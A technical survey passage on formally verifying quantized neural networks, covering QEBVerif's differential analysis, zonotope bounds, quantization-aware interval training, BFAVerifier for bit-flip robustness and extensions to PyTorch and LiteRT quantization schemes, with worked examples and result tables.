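The first term carries earlier errors forward, and the second is the error from rounding the weights. Both contain a small factor, so the range can stay narrow even when x varies widely. The method then adds the difference between the biases, plus half a quantization step in each direction for rounding the neuron's output.

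ReLU and clipping require separate cases. A real-valued neuron may be always active, always inactive, or either, depending on the input. A quantized neuron has six possibilities because it can also reach its upper limit, so pairing the two gives 18 combinations.

Zhang, Song and Sun illustrate the method with a network that computes

0.3·max(0, 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂) + 0.7·max(0, −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)

The quantized version stores weights in steps of 1/4, so 1.2 becomes 1.25 and 0.3 becomes 0.25. Its first integer input ranges from 6 to 12 and its second from 3 to 9. That gives only 49 possible inputs, so the bounds are easy to compare with the true errors.

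| Method | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds for each network, subtracted | −0.354 | 0.330 |
| Differential analysis | −0.245 | 0.118 |
| Checking all 49 inputs | −0.152 | 0.002 |

For a smaller region of nine inputs, the paper gives a maximum error of 0.067, which holds if ties round up. On the input (9, 5), one hidden neuron's value is exactly 2.5, and rounding it to 2 instead of 3 raises the maximum error to 0.071. The differential analysis allows for a rounding error of half a step in either direction, so it covers both results.

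A more precise version of the analysis expresses each bound as a linear function of the network's inputs, so that related errors can partly cancel. The table shows results for 8-bit digit classifiers. For each network, the researchers tried to prove five error bounds, from 1 to 8, for each of 30 images at radius 3, a total of 150 tasks.

| Hidden layers | Proved by subtracting separate bounds | Proved by differential analysis with intervals | Proved by differential analysis with linear functions |
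|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| Two of 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| Three of 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Two of 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| Four of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Some of the unproved bounds may be false. A proved bound can also be too loose to help. For example, with an error bound of 8, the margin argument works only if the lead is more than 16.

Linear functions did worse than simple subtraction on a 4-bit ACAS Xu network. At radius 3, they proved none of the 25 bounds, while subtraction proved 15. Zhang, Song and Sun attribute this to rounding errors, which are large at such low precision and grow from layer to layer.

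If the differential analysis fails, QEBVerif encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program. The solver then searches for an input on which the error reaches the bound, which makes the method complete.

Zhang, Song and Sun tested the full tool on 2,700 tasks with networks of 4 to 10 bits and a one-hour limit per task. The differential analysis alone settled 60.19% of them, and adding the integer program raised this to 85.67%. Giving the solver the error ranges for hidden neurons as extra constraints raised it to 88.59%, which left 308 tasks undecided.

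For classifiers, QEBVerif checks the error bound only for the predicted label. The differential analysis computes an error range for every output, which is already enough for the margin argument, but the integer program would require a separate query for each of the other labels.

The researchers also compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one network on 30 images. The 8-bit version had smaller errors and was more robust, and they suggest the two may be related. One network at two bit widths is weak evidence for this, especially as Giacobbe and colleagues found that robustness does not always increase with the number of bits.

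### Zonotopes: rounding and clipping in one step

Debbas and colleagues bound the error with zonotopes, which write each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5t₁. Subtracting this input from itself cancels t₁ and gives exactly 0, whereas interval bounds treat the two copies as unrelated.

Multiplying by weights and adding preserves this form exactly, but rounding and clipping do not. Debbas and colleagues therefore enclose both operations in a single sloping strip:

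λx + μ − e ≤ y ≤ λx + μ + e

Here x is the neuron's value before rounding and y is its integer output. There are six cases, depending on where the range of x lies relative to the clipping limits. They give λ, μ and e for each case and prove that no narrower strip contains all possible outputs.

Suppose x lies between −2.5 and 3.3, and the clipping limits are 0 and 15. The range crosses only the lower limit, and the largest possible output is 3.

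1. The slope is λ = 3 / (3 + 2.5 − 0.5) = 0.6.
2. The upper edge is 0.6x + 1.5. It touches the staircase at x = −2.5, where the output is 0, and at x = 2.5, where the output rises to 3.
3. The lower edge is 0.6x − 0.3. It touches the staircase at x = 0.5, where the output stops being 0.
4. The strip's centre line is therefore 0.6x + 0.6, so μ = 0.6 and e = 0.9.

At x = 2, for instance, the strip allows values from 0.9 to 2.7, which include the true output of 2.

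In zonotope form, the input x = 0.4 + 2.9t₁ gives the output y = 0.84 + 1.74t₁ + 0.9t₂. The output still depends on t₁, so later layers can cancel t₁ terms that neurons share. Approximating the rounding first and then the ReLU would add two unknowns instead of one and increase e to about 1.12.

The new expression on its own allows y to range from −1.8 to 3.48, although the true output is never below 0 or above 3. A second version of the method uses constrained zonotopes to add these limits as inequalities, then finds the final error range by linear programming.

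Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with the linear-function form of QEBVerif's differential analysis on ten ACAS Xu networks. They used 6, 8 and 10 bits and varied the inputs around a single test point. The table gives the average width of the error range.

| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif's differential analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
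| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes averaged at most 3 milliseconds at every radius. As the radius grew from 3 to 26, the average time rose from 94 to 691 milliseconds for constrained zonotopes and from 422 to 660 for QEBVerif.

Constrained zonotopes gave narrower ranges than QEBVerif at radii 3 and 6, but wider ones from radius 13 upwards. Their advantage at small radii also depends on the bit width. At radius 6 with 6 bits, the average width was 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 10 bits, QEBVerif's ranges were slightly narrower, at 2.8 against 3.7.

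The results at large radii are probably explained by the fact that Debbas and colleagues bound the real-valued and quantized networks separately, with no shared unknowns, and then subtract the output ranges. The resulting range includes the full variation of both outputs, which is the weakness that differential analysis was designed to avoid. At radius 19, the zonotope ranges changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths, so they mostly reflected the spread of the outputs rather than the quantization error. Using the same unknowns for both networks' inputs barely changed the average width, probably because most of the width came from unknowns added at later layers.

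Most of these ranges are too wide to be useful. QEBVerif's ACAS Xu tests used error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4. If every output had even the narrower average error range at radius 13, the right label would need to lead by more than 74. Plain zonotopes still provide a first check that takes little compute.

### Training networks that interval bounds can verify

Interval bounds often fail because they widen from layer to layer. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) trains the network so that its bounds stay narrow. The intervals follow the quantized arithmetic directly, so the proof does not involve the real-valued model.

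Each layer multiplies its integer sum by a constant M, rounds down and clips. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2, a bias of 4 and M = 1/8. Its first input lies between 8 and 12, and its second between 2 and 6.

1. At the centre of both ranges, the sum is 3 × 10 − 2 × 4 + 4 = 26.
2. Each input can move by 2, so the sum can move by up to 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. It therefore lies between 16 and 36.
3. Multiplying by 1/8 gives 2 and 4.5. Rounding down gives an output between 2 and 4.

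Training penalizes any overlap between the correct label's range of scores and the other labels' ranges, and gradually raises the radius from 0 to 4. To compute gradients, it treats rounding as a straight line, as EQV's counterexample search does.

They trained 8-bit convolutional networks and allowed 20 seconds per image for verification. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness.

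| Images | No change | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | Earlier result at radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 36% |

The last column shows results from Henzinger and colleagues' SMT verifier, which they ran on small 6-bit networks without this kind of training. The comparison therefore reflects both a different verifier and networks that are much easier to verify.

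Lechner and colleagues also turn interval bounds into a complete method. If the bounds don't prove the property and a gradient search finds no counterexample, the verifier splits the input region along its widest dimension and checks each half. There are finitely many integer inputs, so repeated splitting eventually produces regions with a single image, for which the bounds are exact. With 784 pixels, however, splitting each pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

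In practice, splitting made little difference, and nearly all of the benefit came from training. Splitting reduced the share of undecided images from 19.23% to 18.51% on Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, and from 3.51% to 3.47% on MNIST.

The published procedure also mishandles ties. It requires the right label to score strictly higher than every other label, but the network resolves ties in favour of the first label. If a region contains a single image and the right label ties with a later one, the network is correct but the test fails. The verifier cannot split the region any further, so the procedure as printed would never finish. Accepting ties with later labels would fix this.

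Training was much less successful on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The researchers varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Weight decay | No change | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Lechner and colleagues trace the problem to clipping. The interval bounds can reach the clipping limits even when the neuron's actual values do not. The gradient is 0 beyond a limit, so training can no longer narrow the bounds. They suggest choosing the quantization range to fit the bounds instead of the observed activations.

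### Bit flips in stored weights

An attacker can change the network instead of its input. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory until electrical leakage flips bits in a neighbouring row. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 turns it into −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether any such flip could change the network's label for any input in a given region.

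Checking every modified network separately is slow because a network with 109,700 parameters of 8 bits each has 877,600 possible single-bit flips. BFAVerifier instead replaces one parameter at a time with a range that covers all its possible flipped values, and bounds the network's outputs.

Flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight of −1 (1111 in binary) gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool analyses positive and negative values separately because a range that spans 0 gives looser bounds. If a range is still too wide, the tool halves it and repeats the analysis. It passes any parameters that remain unproved to a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

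Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and allowed an attacker to flip up to four bits of one parameter. The bounding stage was up to 30 times faster than checking the modified networks one by one, and it proved a similar number of tasks. The integer program resolved many of the remaining tasks.

BFAVerifier assumes that only the weights and biases are quantized, and that the network converts them back to real numbers before use and never rounds its activations. This matches weight-only quantization, except that it ignores floating-point rounding. For a network that computes in integers, the result would apply only to a simplified model of it.

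A flipped bit can affect an integer kernel in ways this model omits. Suppose neighbouring weights of 5 and −20 form a pair on an Intel processor without VNNI. Flipping the sign bit of the 5 gives −123. The negative weights now add up to −143, below the safe limit of −128, so the pair's 16-bit sum can saturate.

### What changes with arbitrary scales and zero points

None of the four methods assumes the full scheme that PyTorch or LiteRT uses.

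| Method | Scales | Zero points | Rounding of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEBVerif | Powers of two | None | To nearest |
| Zonotopes | Powers of two | None | To nearest, ties to even |
| Interval training | Any M in the formula, usually a power of two | None | Down |
| BFAVerifier | Arbitrary, one per layer | None | None |

Debbas and colleagues define arbitrary scales and zero points in their background section, but their layer formula uses only powers of two. Extending it takes few changes. For a PyTorch layer with a ReLU, the calculation becomes

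x = m·Σ(W − z_w)(X − z_x) + b/s_y

Y − z_y = clip(round(x), 0, 255 − z_y)

W and X are the integer weights and inputs, m is the multiplier s_w·s_x / s_y, and b is the real-valued bias. The first line is linear in the inputs, so a zonotope represents it exactly. The only effect of per-channel scales is that each neuron has its own m. In the second line, the strip formulas apply to Y − z_y with an upper limit of 255 − z_y. For example, if the output zero point z_y is 3, the limit is 252.

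To compare the result with the real-valued network, the verifier multiplies Y − z_y by s_y. The same scaling changes QEBVerif's allowance for rounding to s_y/2, which can differ from layer to layer.

The strip includes both of its edges, so it needs no strict inequalities. Arbitrary multipliers therefore do not create the numerical problem that EQV has with its small constant ε. QEBVerif's integer program would still have that problem.

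A verifier can cover differences between kernels by adding a small uncertainty to x before applying the strip. For LiteRT's double rounding, 2^(−n−1) of a step in each direction is enough, which is 1/256 of a step when n = 7. Without this allowance, the strip can exclude a kernel's output when the upper end of x's range is a tie. For example, if the largest possible x is exactly 2.5, rounding ties to even gives a largest output of 2, so the strip excludes the 3 that a kernel might produce by rounding up.

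QEBVerif and the zonotope method leave the final scores unrounded, whereas a fully quantized PyTorch or LiteRT network usually rounds them to 8 bits. This rounding can add half a quantization step to each score's error, so the margin argument needs the top score to lead by one more step. Clipping is more serious because it makes any two scores above the representable range equal, so the verifier also has to show that the scores stay within that range.

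Interval bounds are easier to adapt because requantization preserves the order of accumulator values. A verifier can run the kernel's requantization routine on the lowest and highest accumulator values, and the two results bound the output for any scale, zero point or rounding rule. On Intel processors without VNNI, the accumulator bounds must allow for 16-bit saturation unless the verifier can rule it out.
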